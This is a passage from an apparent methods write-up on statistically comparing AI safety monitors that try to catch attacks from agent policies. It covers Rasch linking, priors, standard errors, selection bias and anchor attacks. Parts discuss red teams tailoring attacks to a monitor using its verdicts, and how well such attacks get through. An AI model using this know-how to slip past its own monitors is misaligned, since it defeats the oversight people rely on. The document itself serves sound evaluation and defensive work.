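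An evaluator can check whether a design is connected before running any tests, but can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) works out which designs and spreads of strength will satisfy the condition with high probability. For monitors, this means choosing linking attacks that the monitors on both sides sometimes catch and sometimes miss. The number of catches and misses needed depends on sampling error.

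### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis combines the test data with a prior, a probability distribution describing which skills and strengths are plausible before the tests. It always gives an answer, even for a disconnected design.

Take the original puzzle again, without monitor A's result on set 2. Suppose that the prior draws both monitors' skills from one normal distribution and both sets' strengths from another. With unlimited transcripts, the data fix monitor A's lead over set 1 at 2.20 logits. The prior then determines how much of that lead to attribute to a good monitor and how much to weak attacks. The monitor's part is:

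s_θ² / (s_θ² + s_b²)

Here s_θ is the standard deviation that the prior gives to monitor skill, and s_b is the one it gives to attack strength. The same fraction applies to B's lead of 0.85, so the estimated difference between the monitors is this fraction of 1.35:

| s_θ | s_b | Estimated θ_A − θ_B | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
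| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.26 |

All three rows use the same data, but an evaluator who expects monitors to differ more than attacks gets a difference four times as large as one who expects the reverse. Monitor A also ranks first in every row, although the extra test showed that B was better by 0.65 logits.

The uncertainty in the last column would not shrink with more transcripts, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. In the top row, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 2.6, which includes the right answer. Seeing the whole interval will not mislead readers, but seeing only a ranked list of estimates might. Evaluators can detect the problem by refitting the model with a different prior. If a comparison changes a great deal despite thousands of transcripts, the result depends mainly on the prior.

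Analysts without a Bayesian model sometimes do the same thing with invented data. Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data* gives a "quick (but arbitrary) solution" of adding two imaginary people who alternate between right and wrong answers on every question. In the puzzle, these would be two imaginary monitors that each caught half of each set. The program would then estimate that the sets were equally strong and report that monitor A was better by 1.35 logits.

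Such assumptions can be reasonable when groups are formed at random. If an exam board assigns candidates to raters at random, Linacre accepts that the groups may have similar average ability, although some candidates will still gain or lose by chance. If one red team wrote a single pool of attacks and split it at random between two studies, the two sets should have similar average strength. There is no such reason to expect similar averages if the attacks come from two red teams with different methods and budgets.

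The choice of prior is less of a problem when a design is connected but a monitor has a perfect score. Suppose a monitor catches all 100 attacks of known strength 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate of its skill is infinite. With a normal prior centred on 0, the most probable skill is 3.4 if the prior's standard deviation is 1 and 4.5 if it is 2. Both estimates imply that the monitor catches at least 96% of such attacks, and finding a few misses would bring them closer together.

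### Attacks tailored to each monitor

The Rasch model assumes that an attack has the same strength against every monitor. This assumption fails if a red team develops its attacks against one monitor at a time, using that monitor's verdicts as feedback. An attack's strength then depends on the monitor, so the strength parameter b no longer describes the attack alone. The design is also disconnected, because no two monitors read the same attack.

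An exam can be tailored to each candidate and still separate the candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes computerised adaptive testing, in which the computer chooses each next question to give the most information at the candidate's current estimated ability. In the Rasch model, that is a question the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Good and poor candidates therefore get similar percentages right, but their ability estimates differ because they answered questions of different difficulty. This works if the questions come from a common bank whose difficulties the examiners have already estimated from shared data. There is no such estimate for an attack that a red team has just developed against one monitor.

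Evaluators can still estimate how well each monitor withstands a given red-team procedure by keeping the procedure the same across monitors, instead of the attack. Suppose a red team spends 20 hours on each of two monitors, X and Y, with the same method and number of queries. If X catches 60% of the attacks developed against it and Y catches 50%, then X did better against this procedure at this budget, by 0.41 logits.

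The comparison combines two properties of the monitors:

logit P(catch) = θ − b − g

Here b is the strength the procedure's attacks would have without tailoring, and g is the strength they gain from being tailored to that monitor. The tailored tests determine only differences between monitors in θ − g, so if monitor X has a higher θ − g, it may be more skilled, or the red team may have found it harder to adapt to. For a developer who expects attackers to have access to the monitor, θ − g is more useful than θ alone.

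Results have to include the red team's budget, because more effort produces stronger attacks, as it did with policy C. The stopping rule also matters, because if a red team works on each monitor until half its attacks get through, every monitor will have a catch rate of 50% and only the effort required will distinguish them.

To restore the link, evaluators can save the attacks and run every monitor on all of them. The results might be:

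| | Attacks developed against X | Attacks developed against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor X | 60% | 85% |
| Monitor Y | 80% | 50% |

Each monitor does worse on the attacks developed against it. If tailoring helps attacks equally against both monitors, we can separate its effect from monitor skill. Monitor X scores 0.98 logits below monitor Y on the attacks developed against X, and 1.73 logits above it on those developed against Y. Averaging these two differences cancels the strengths of both attack sets and the gain from tailoring, and gives X a lead of 0.38 logits. The gain from tailoring is 1.36 logits.

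These four results can't show whether tailoring helps attacks equally against X and Y. If it gained one logit more against X, X's true lead would be half a logit larger. Testing both monitors on attacks that the red team developed without feedback from either would resolve this, because the attacks would be tailored to neither. The red team behind policies A to D worked in roughly this way.

Replayed attacks measure transfer, which is how well attacks developed against one monitor work on another. They can greatly understate what a tailored attack would achieve. Monitor Y caught 80% of the attacks developed against monitor X, but only 50% of those developed against itself. If a new monitor has been tested only on replayed attacks, its catch rate can be compared with other monitors' rates on the same attacks, but it may fall once a red team targets the new monitor, as Y's did. Evaluators who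 want to compare monitors and also measure their catch rates against tailored attacks need both replayed attacks and a red-team test of each monitor.

Replay also assumes the transcript would have been the same under every monitor, which is true if monitors read finished transcripts. If a monitor can block an action while the agent is working, the agent might do something else after the block, and the saved transcript doesn't show what.

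*ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), a robot-building contest for language models, uses the same kind of replay. Each model designs a robot that fights other models' robots in a simulated arena. New entrants can fight the saved robots of older models without anyone rerunning those models. In the final round, the best robots from 21 models all fought one another, so the design was fully connected. When Tiwary and colleagues replayed the tournament from new random starting positions, 201 of the 210 pairwise rankings stayed the same. This shows that the rankings of those saved robots are reliable, but not that the same models would produce equally good robots if they started again. Similarly, testing with a saved set of attacks doesn't show whether the red team would produce equally strong attacks if it started again.

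### Human precedents for crossed designs

Radiologists have long used study designs in which every reader sees every case. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* calls these designs "fully crossed" and contrasts them with split-plot designs. According to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, studies that compare two imaging methods most often have every reader judge all the cases with both methods. In *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, two groups of 20 and 16 radiologists each read the same 60 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer.

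Crossing lets researchers distinguish a weak reader from a hard case. If two groups had read different mammograms, comparing them would have posed the same problem as comparing monitors A and B. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* adds that for results to apply beyond the study, both the readers and the cases must be representative, and the analysis must account for variation in both. An evaluator who tests two monitors on many transcripts has sampled the attacks much better than the monitors. Radiology studies also have few readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* found a median of six in the published studies it reviewed.

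A monitor without memory can review the same case twice without a gap between the reviews. When a radiologist reads a case twice, researchers often wait at least a month between readings so that the radiologist will not remember it.

Outside the laboratory, full crossing is often impractical, so researchers use models to estimate the missing results. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* represents each reading of a mammogram as the sum of a reader effect and a case effect, with separate effects for cases with and without cancer. It then simulates how every reader would have judged every case. The puzzle's prediction that monitor B would catch 94.5% of set 1 estimates a missing result in the same way, and it depends just as much on the model being right.

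Research on lie detection is closer to monitoring, because the person being judged is trying to deceive. Participants called judges watch or listen to other people, called senders, and decide whether each is lying. When many judges assess the same senders, researchers can calculate both how accurate each judge is and how easily judges can tell when each sender is lying. *Deceptively simple* argues that most studies nevertheless treat all lies as equal in quality, and that few have measured how well individuals lie.

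A 2008 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo compared how much judges differ in accuracy at telling lies from truths with how much senders, the people being judged, differ in detectability. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, report that it covered 247 samples, with 12,704 judges and 6,060 senders. After allowing for measurement error, judges differed much less in accuracy than senders did in detectability. Judges' accuracy scores were also very inconsistent, with an estimated reliability of 0.13, when researchers usually want about 0.70. The reliability for senders' detectability was 0.67. Judges who were better at recognising lies were no better at recognising truths (the correlation was −0.09). Judges did differ in credulity, the share of senders they believed, which corresponds to a monitor's flagging threshold.

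In two experiments of their own, Law and colleagues also found that the result depended more on the sender than on the judge. In one, 123 English-speaking students judged the same 12 German speakers, whose words they could not understand. In the other, the judges were native German speakers.

The finding about people may not hold for monitors, which range from nearly useless to very good. People on average do little better than chance at this task, which leaves little room for differences in skill. But the same method works if several monitors read the same attacks. An evaluator can then compare the spread of θ across monitors with the spread of b across attacks to see whether the choice of monitor or the choice of attack affects the catch rate more.

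## Precision with few monitors and rare misses

A connected design makes the difference between two monitors identifiable, but a real study may have too little data to estimate it precisely. In a study with three monitors and 60 attacks, for example, a good monitor may miss only one or two attacks. Chance alone can then produce errors in the estimated difference that are larger than the difference itself.

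### The standard error of a logit

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error due to chance. If a monitor catches each of n independent attacks with probability p, the observed catch rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert this to logits, we multiply it by the slope of the logit curve at p, which is 1/(p(1 − p)):

SE(logit) = √(p(1 − p)/n) × 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/√(np(1 − p))

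With 60 attacks, the formula gives:

| True catch rate | Expected misses | SE, percentage points | SE, logits | SE, Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 6.5 | 0.26 | 45 |
| 90% | 6 | 3.9 | 0.43 | 75 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 225 |

As the catch rate rises from 50% to 99%, the standard error shrinks in percentage points but grows in logits. When misses are rare, np(1 − p) is close to the expected number of misses, so precision in logits depends on the number of misses rather than the number of transcripts. At a 99% catch rate, evaluators would need about 545 attacks to get a standard error of 0.43 logits, compared with 60 attacks at a 90% catch rate.

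If monitors A and B in the original puzzle had each been tested on 60 attacks, the 1.35-logit gap between their catch rates of 90% and 70% would have a standard error of 0.51. The 95% interval would run from 0.3 to 2.4 logits, even before allowing for any difference between the attack sets.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when the expected number of misses is small. A monitor with a true catch rate of 99% has a 55% chance of catching all 60 attacks. If it does, its estimated logit is infinite.

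### No misses at all

A perfect score still limits how high the miss rate can be. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in 60 attacks is (1 − q)^60, which falls below 5% once q exceeds 4.9%, so a perfect score on 60 attacks is compatible with any miss rate up to about 5%. For n attacks without a miss, the limit is approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. In logits, the monitor's lead over the 60 attacks is at least 2.9, with no upper limit. Lowering the limit on the miss rate to 1% would take 300 attacks without a miss, and 0.1% would take 3,000.

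With 60 catches out of 60, two common methods give an interval of zero width. The Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error is zero because p(1 − p) is zero. The percentile bootstrap redraws the results at random, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated rates, but every redraw consists of 60 catches. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests of text classifiers and found these two methods the least accurate. The Wilson interval, one of the better alternatives, puts the miss rate between 0% and 6.0%. Anglin also proposes adding one invented success and one invented failure before bootstrapping, which would give an interval from 0% to 4.8%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, likewise warns against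 bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

A prior makes the estimate finite, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes using one for language model tests. With a flat prior on the miss rate, no misses in 60 attacks give a posterior mean of 1.6%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, the mean is 0.8%. The data can't show which is closer to the true miss rate, so the upper end of the interval deserves more attention than the estimate.

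### How few monitors are too few

In most studies, monitor skill is easier to estimate than the strength of a single transcript. Suppose five monitors each read 500 attack transcripts once and catch about 90% of them. If the attacks are of similar strength, each monitor's skill has a standard error of about 0.15 logits, because it is estimated from 500 verdicts. Each transcript's strength is estimated from only five verdicts, so its standard error is about 1.5 logits.

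Running the same monitors again only partly helps. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out that repeated queries reduce the noise in one model's answers but don't add independent models. In their simulations, the error in item parameters fell as 1/√N, where N is the number of different models.

AI benchmarks usually have far more items and far fewer test-takers than the human exams for which psychometricians developed their software, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of latent-trait methods under these conditions. Jiang and colleagues took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks, simulated results under three latent-trait models, and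 compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions.

Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution for the abilities, usually a normal one, and finds the item parameters that make the results most probable when averaged over that distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many sets of parameter values in proportion to how well they fit both the data and a prior. The computation it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns, according to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020). Variational inference is faster because it fits a simpler distribution that approximates the one MCMC samples from. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate an ability for each model and four parameters for each item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate and an upper limit on the chance of success. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026)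 notes that the network gives only point estimates and adds a method for calculating their uncertainty.

Jiang and colleagues found that the classical estimators could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when the models were few or their abilities were not normally distributed. Most monitor studies are small enough for MCMC, so computing time should seldom be an obstacle, but a slower method does not make up for having too few monitors. Few or unevenly spread monitors are the more relevant problem, because a study's monitors may all run on two or three language models and form clusters of similar skill.

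The 2PL needs more monitors than the Rasch model because it also has to estimate each attack's discrimination. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted both to results from 15 language models. The Rasch model converged and reproduced the language models' original ranking exactly. The 2PL failed to converge after two million evaluations of its objective function, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 logits. The paper cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for a stable 2PL.

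*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* appears to contradict this, since its 2PL recovered the true rankings of 8 to 12 simulated systems almost perfectly. In its security example, the rank correlation with the truth was 1.00 for the 2PL and 0.81 for simple averages. But the simulation had only six or eight items per field, with 200 to 1,000 trials for each tested pair of system and item. It also generated the data from the same model it then fitted. A monitor study with hundreds of different transcripts and one verdict on each is a much harder case.

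Sun and colleagues got a more optimistic result from real data. They estimated item difficulties from 12 language models, with up to 32 runs per item, then left out one model at a time and refitted. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones, which is good evidence that no single model determined the results. However, any two of these fits share at least ten models, so their errors are largely the same and the correlation would be high even if the difficulties were inaccurate. Sun and colleagues also chose models spread across the whole range of ability, which avoids one of the conditions that caused problems in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues.

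### Removing or pooling the attack strengths

The simplest way to fit a Rasch model is joint maximum likelihood, which picks the skills and strengths that together make the results most probable. With few monitors, this exaggerates the differences in skill between them. In the earlier example, two monitors read the same 200 attacks. Monitor 1 caught 40 that monitor 2 missed, and monitor 2 caught 10 that monitor 1 missed. When only one monitor catches an attack, the best-fitting strength for that attack is halfway between the two skills. Each monitor is therefore half the skill difference away from the attack, so the method doubles the difference to fit the 40-to-10 split. It gives 2 × ln(40/10) = 2.77 logits instead of 1.39. With k monitors, the exaggeration is roughly a factor of k/(k − 1), so it shrinks as monitors are added. Adding attacks doesn't reduce it, because each attack adds another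 unknown strength.

Conditional likelihood, which cancels the attack strengths, avoids this bias. Its estimate, ln(m/n), has a standard error of √(1/m + 1/n), here 0.35 logits, so the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 2.1. Only attacks on which the monitors disagree add precision, so if two excellent monitors disagree on five attacks out of 500, only those five inform the comparison. The method also depends on the Rasch model being correct, and evaluators who want attack strengths must estimate them separately.

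Another option is to keep the attack strengths in the model but treat them as draws from a common distribution. Exam software usually treats the test-takers' skills this way because test-takers are numerous. In a monitor study, the attacks are numerous rather than the monitors, so it makes sense to apply the distribution to attack strength instead of monitor skill. The Rasch model allows this because skill and strength enter its formula symmetrically, apart from the sign.

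Hierarchical Bayesian models apply the same idea at several levels, such as policies, tasks and transcripts. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend them for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, partly because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The models use partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when the estimate is less certain. If policies differ in strength with a standard deviation of s, the fraction of a policy's observed distance from the average that remains is about:

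s² / (s² + SE²)

With s = 1, a policy keeps 84% of its distance if its standard error is 0.43, but only 37% if its standard error is 1.30. This shrinkage usually improves the estimates as a group, but it can hide one exceptionally strong policy that the evaluators tested only briefly. It also requires an estimate of s, which is hard to get from four policies, so the prior on s may matter a great deal. Luettgau and colleagues list further drawbacks: analysts have to choose and justify the priors, and check that the sampling has converged.

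### Probabilities in place of yes/no answers

Among measurements between 0 and 1 with average μ, a yes/no verdict has the largest possible variance, μ(1 − μ). Takayama and Shimizu therefore developed a 2PL that accepts a model's probability of a correct answer alongside ordinary right and wrong answers. In a simulation that started with 100 models with yes/no results, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the item errors slightly more than adding 100 more with yes/no results. When the simulation started with 100 models with probabilities, adding a few with yes/no results made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight.

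The gain depends on both kinds of data having the same expected value. Takayama and Shimizu checked this on 22 language models in two public collections of results, one with probabilities and one with yes/no answers. The yes/no answers tended to give higher ability estimates, probably in large part because a model that always picks its most likely option will choose the right one every time, even if it gives that option a probability of only 60%.

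A monitor that gives a transcript a suspicion score of 0.7 and flags everything above 0.5 will flag that transcript every time, not 70% of the time, so evaluators can't put the score into the Rasch formula as a catch probability. They can instead use the model with several thresholds per monitor, or run the monitor repeatedly and use the share of runs in which it flags the transcript. Repeated runs take more compute and add little if the monitor nearly always gives the same verdict.

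### Clustering by task, transcript and reading

The formulas for standard errors assume independent results, but attacks on the same task tend to be easy or hard together, and repeated readings of one transcript are even more alike. Suppose a study has T tasks, K transcripts per task and R readings per transcript. The variance of its overall catch rate is:

v_task/T + v_transcript/(TK) + v_reading/(TKR)

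The three v terms are the variances between tasks, between transcripts on the same task, and between readings of the same transcript. Suppose each is 0.04, and the study has 30 tasks, six transcripts per task and one reading per transcript. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points. Ten readings per transcript would reduce it only to 4.0 points, but spreading the same 180 transcripts over 60 tasks would reduce it to 3.3.

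Policy C's results show the effect. Its miss rate was 20.8%, with a 95% interval from 12.5% to 29.6%, about as wide as 87 independent transcripts would give. The set contained 180 transcripts, although some didn't count because they failed to reach their goal.

A hierarchical bootstrap calculates such intervals by redrawing tasks first, then transcripts within each drawn task, then readings within each drawn transcript. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for computer-using agents, and warns that redrawing only the individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty. When comparing two monitors, evaluators should use the same redrawn sample for both, so that the difficulty of the drawn attacks affects both rates. *GraSP* (2026) also uses a paired bootstrap to compare two methods for AI agents, redrawing the runs and then the tasks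 10,000 times.

Researchers have not settled on one method for every sample size. Anglin compared the hierarchical bootstrap with the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole clusters and keeps their contents unchanged. The hierarchical version was more accurate when each person in the data had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that cluster bootstrap estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, while hierarchical Bayesian estimates of how reasoning affected agents' performance were four times less sensitive to it. Part of this stability may come from the prior, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. None of the bootstraps can handle zero misses unless the evaluator adds invented results.

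### A parameter-recovery simulation

Evaluators can check whether their data are sufficient by simulating a study in which they know the right answers. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, did this for data with the same shape as a monitor evaluation. They had 17 language models grade students' short answers to science questions, and recorded whether each grade matched the experts' grade. The graders correspond to monitors, the students' answers to attack transcripts, and the questions to tasks. Their model is the Rasch model with an extra term u for how well a particular grader does on a particular question:

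logit P(correct grade) = θ − b + u

They rejected the 2PL because it would have needed a separate discrimination for every student answer. The simulation had five steps:

1. Fit the model to the real grades, with penalties that keep the estimates from becoming extreme.
2. Treat the fitted abilities, difficulties and question terms as the truth, and calculate each grader's probability of grading each answer correctly.
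3. Draw a new set of right and wrong grades at random from these probabilities.
4. Fit the model to the simulated grades in exactly the same way as before.
5. Put the new estimates on the original scale by matching their mean and standard deviation, then compare them with the values from step 2.

Cong and colleagues repeated the simulation ten times for each of two datasets. They also split the real data in half at random, fitted the model to each half and compared the results. They split the students' answers to test the abilities and the graders to test the difficulties.

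| | Recovery: correlation | Recovery: typical error (logits) | Split halves: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader ability, SciEntsBank | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.996 |
| Grader ability, Beetle | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.994 |
| Answer difficulty, SciEntsBank | 0.896 | 0.51 | 0.791 |
| Answer difficulty, Beetle | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.786 |

The abilities were very precise, while the difficulties had a typical error of half a logit, or about 87 Elo points. For an attack that a monitor catches 90% of the time, an error of that size would change the predicted catch rate to 84% or 94%. The split halves of the real data show the same contrast. Cong and colleagues think this is because each ability estimate is based on many student answers, while each difficulty estimate is based on far fewer graders, only eight or nine when the 17 are split in half.

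The recovery figures are a best case, because the simulated data follow the fitted model exactly. Matching the standard deviations in step 5 also hides errors of scale. For example, joint maximum likelihood with two monitors doubles every difference but would still pass this test with a perfect correlation. Evaluators who plan to report differences in logits should align only the zero point and compare the estimates without rescaling them. They should also simulate their own number of monitors and catch rates, since five monitors that catch 98% of attacks provide far less information about difficulty than 17 graders who often disagree. Running the simulation before the study, with plausible values in place of fitted ones, shows whether the planned number of attacks is enough.

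### Selection on noise

Red teams usually try many versions of an attack and keep the one that works best, so some of that version's apparent strength is luck. Suppose a red team tests 20 versions on 30 transcripts each, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the highest of the 20 observed miss rates will average about 21%, which makes the winning version look 0.9 logits stronger than it is. With 300 transcripts per version, the highest rate would average about 13%.

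Monitor developers face the same bias in the other direction. Arawjo gives the example of a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts using 30 test items. If all 40 combinations had a true catch rate of 80% and their results were independent, the one that scored highest would appear to catch about 94%.

The remedy is to choose the version on one set of runs and estimate its strength on another. Arawjo notes that machine learning researchers routinely separate tuning data from test data, but that developers of systems that use language models as judges rarely do. New runs on the same tasks remove the effect of luck in individual transcripts and verdicts. If the red team also chose the version because it happened to suit those tasks, the evaluators need new tasks as well.

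Fresh runs also help separate luck from tailoring. If an attack's miss rate against the monitor used in development falls from 21% to 10% on new transcripts from the same tasks, the drop is probably due to luck. If the rate stays at 21% on the new transcripts but is only 10% against a second monitor of equal skill, the attack may have a real advantage against the first monitor.

The highest miss rates for policies B and C may have some of this bias, because each is the maximum over several levels of red-team effort. For policy C, the bias could be a few percentage points, far too little to explain the rise from 5.1% to 20.8%.

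Partial pooling can reduce the bias when fresh runs are too expensive, but only if the analysis includes every version the red team tried. A model fitted only to the winner's 30 transcripts can't account for the 19 other versions that did worse.

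## Putting attacks from different studies on one scale

Monitor studies that share neither attacks nor monitors have no common scale. Exam boards face the same problem every year because they write new questions for each sitting, so that pupils can't memorize the old ones. They solve it with linking, a set of methods for placing results from separate tests on one scale, and most of these methods also apply to monitors.

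### How exam boards link their tests

In one standard design, last year's pupils sat one exam, this year's pupils sit another, and both groups answer an extra set of questions, called the anchor. If both groups average 60% on their own exam but this year's pupils do better on the anchor, this year's pupils are stronger and their exam was harder. The exam board then adjusts the scores for the difference in difficulty. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the usual rules for an anchor. It should resemble the whole exam in content and average difficulty, contain at least 20 questions or 20% of the exam, and appear under the same conditions both times. The board should also check whether any anchor question works differently the second time.

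Some exam boards keep an item bank, a pool of questions whose difficulties they have already estimated on one scale. A new exam contains some questions from the bank and some new ones. The board uses the old questions to estimate the new ones' difficulties on the same scale, then adds the new ones to the bank. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes a similar bank of attacks for red-teaming. One evaluator could draw a broad sample of attacks from it and another only hard attacks of one type, and both could still report their results on the same scale.

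For monitors, the anchor could be a set of attack transcripts that both studies use. The minimum of 20 is too low here, because a study has far fewer monitors than an exam board has pupils. If three monitors in each study read 20 anchor transcripts once and catch about 80% of them, each study has 60 anchor verdicts, and the estimated difference between the two scales has a standard error of about 0.46 logits. With 200 anchor transcripts, the standard error would be about 0.14 logits.

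### Three anchor attacks in two studies

Suppose two studies each fit a Rasch model and set the average skill of their own monitors to zero. Three groups of attack transcripts appear in both studies and serve as anchors:

| | Strength in study 1 | Strength in study 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −0.8 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Anchor 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

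Every anchor looks weaker in study 2, but the transcripts are the same in both studies, so the monitors in study 2 must be better on average, by an estimated 0.9 logits. Adding 0.9 to every skill and strength from study 2 puts them on study 1's scale. A monitor with a skill of 1.2 in study 2 moves to 2.1, and an attack with a strength of 0.3 moves to 1.2. The difference varies across the three anchors, which gives the shift a standard error of about 0.1.

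The two-parameter model (2PL) needs a second constant, because it leaves the size of the unit open as well as the zero point. If each study sets the standard deviation of its monitors' skills to 1, the study with the more varied monitors has the larger unit. Weeks (2010), in *plink*, which describes a program for linking tests, gives the conversion from one scale to the other:

θ₁ = A × θ₂ + B

b₁ = A × b₂ + B

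a₁ = a₂ / A

The subscripts stand for the two studies. The three changes cancel in a(θ − b), so every catch probability stays the same. Mean/sigma linking sets A to the standard deviation of the anchors' strengths in study 1 divided by their standard deviation in study 2. Mean/mean linking uses the discriminations instead, and sets A to their average in study 2 divided by their average in study 1. Both methods then choose B so that the average anchor strengths match:

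B = mean(b₁) − A × mean(b₂)

If the strengths in the table came from a 2PL, with standard deviations of 0.98 in study 1 and 0.86 in study 2, mean/sigma linking would give A = 1.14 and B = 0.97. If the anchors' discriminations averaged 1.00 in study 1 and 1.04 in study 2, mean/mean linking would give A = 1.04 and B = 0.92. The monitor with a skill of 1.2 would move to 2.34 under mean/sigma and 2.17 under mean/mean. A study 1 monitor with a skill of 2.25 would rank below it under mean/sigma but above it under mean/mean.

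Three anchors are far too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The two methods agree for a monitor whose skill equals the anchors' average strength, and their results differ more the further a monitor's skill is from that average. Evaluators should therefore choose anchors close in strength to the skills of the monitors they are comparing. In the Rasch model, A is always 1, and mean/mean linking reduces to the average difference of 0.9.

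### Matching curves or fitting all the data together

Both methods average the estimated strengths, so one poorly estimated anchor can distort the link. If an anchor is so strong that the monitors hardly ever catch it, its estimated strength might be 6 in one study and 8 in the other by chance. With three anchors, that error alone would move the average difference by 0.67 logits. Yet for a monitor with a skill of 1, strengths of 6 and 8 imply catch rates of 0.7% and 0.1%, which are practically the same.

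Characteristic-curve methods avoid this problem by comparing catch probabilities rather than strengths. Haebara's method, from 1980, calculates each anchor's catch probability in both studies at a range of skill levels, and picks the A and B that minimise the sum of the squared differences. Stocking and Lord's method, from 1983, adds up the probabilities over all the anchors before comparing them. The table shows both comparisons for a monitor with a skill of 0.4, after the shift of 0.9:

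| | Study 1 | Study 2, shifted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 76.9% | 73.1% | −3.7 points |
| Anchor 2 | 50.0% | 52.5% | +2.5 points |
| Anchor 3 | 23.1% | 25.0% | +1.8 points |
| Expected catches out of three | 1.500 | 1.506 | +0.006 |

Haebara's method counts all three differences as errors. The differences nearly cancel in Stocking and Lord's method, so a close match under that method is weaker evidence that the individual anchors agree. Haebara also proposed running the comparison in both directions, because the usual version treats study 1's estimates as error-free.

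*IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial for another program, lists two alternatives to fitting each study separately. An evaluator can fit study 1, then fix the anchors at the strengths estimated there while fitting study 2. Or the evaluator can fit one model to all the data, giving each anchor a single strength and treating tests that nobody ran as missing.

A joint fit uses every verdict, and its standard errors include the uncertainty in the link. But it requires the verdicts themselves, and each new study slightly changes all the earlier estimates. It can also hide disagreement among the anchors. In the example, it would give one strength for each anchor without showing that anchor 1 moved by 0.7 and the others by 1.0. Separate fits are therefore a useful check even for an evaluator who plans to publish a joint fit.

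### Anchor attacks and anchor monitors

A saved attack transcript never changes, and any monitor can read it years later. The main risk is that published transcripts leak into the training data of later monitors, which may then recognise them. Suppose that 5 of 20 anchors have leaked and look 2 logits weaker in the new study than they should. The average difference between the studies rises by 0.5 logits, which inflates the converted skill of every monitor in the new study and makes that study's own attacks look 0.5 logits stronger than they are.

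Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, note that item banks for language models periodically need new questions and difficulty estimates to replace contaminated questions. Zhou and colleagues instead allow for memorised answers when they estimate ability, by rating how unusual each question is.

Anchor attacks can also go stale without leaking, once new monitors catch nearly all of them.

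An anchor monitor is one that evaluators run unchanged in every study, like a pupil who sits both exams. An open-weight model can fill this role because anyone can download and store its parameters, so it stays the same between studies, whereas a pupil learns and forgets between exams. The stored model can't learn leaked attacks, and evaluators can run it on a new attack set as soon as the red team finishes it.

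In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) split large benchmarks into subsets of at least 100 questions and fitted a latent-trait model to each subset separately. More than 3,000 language models had answered all the questions, so Li and colleagues could use them as common test-takers to put the subsets on one scale with mean/sigma linking.

An anchor monitor becomes less useful for measuring attacks as they get stronger, because its skill is fixed. A monitor with a skill of 0 catches about 27% of attacks with a strength of 1, so 100 transcripts would give an estimate of the attack set's strength with a standard error of 0.23 logits. If the attacks have a strength of 5, the monitor catches 0.7% of them and has a 51% chance of missing all 100, in which case there would be no finite estimate of their strength.

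*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a similar limit for anchor questions. Its method estimates each question's difficulty using a reference panel of models, and keeps only questions that at least one of them passes between 20% and 80% of the time. There may be too few questions of suitable difficulty for a model outside the panel's range, so the method generates new ones and places them on the same scale. People evaluating monitors could keep several anchor monitors of different skill, and add a newer one while the old ones still catch some attacks.

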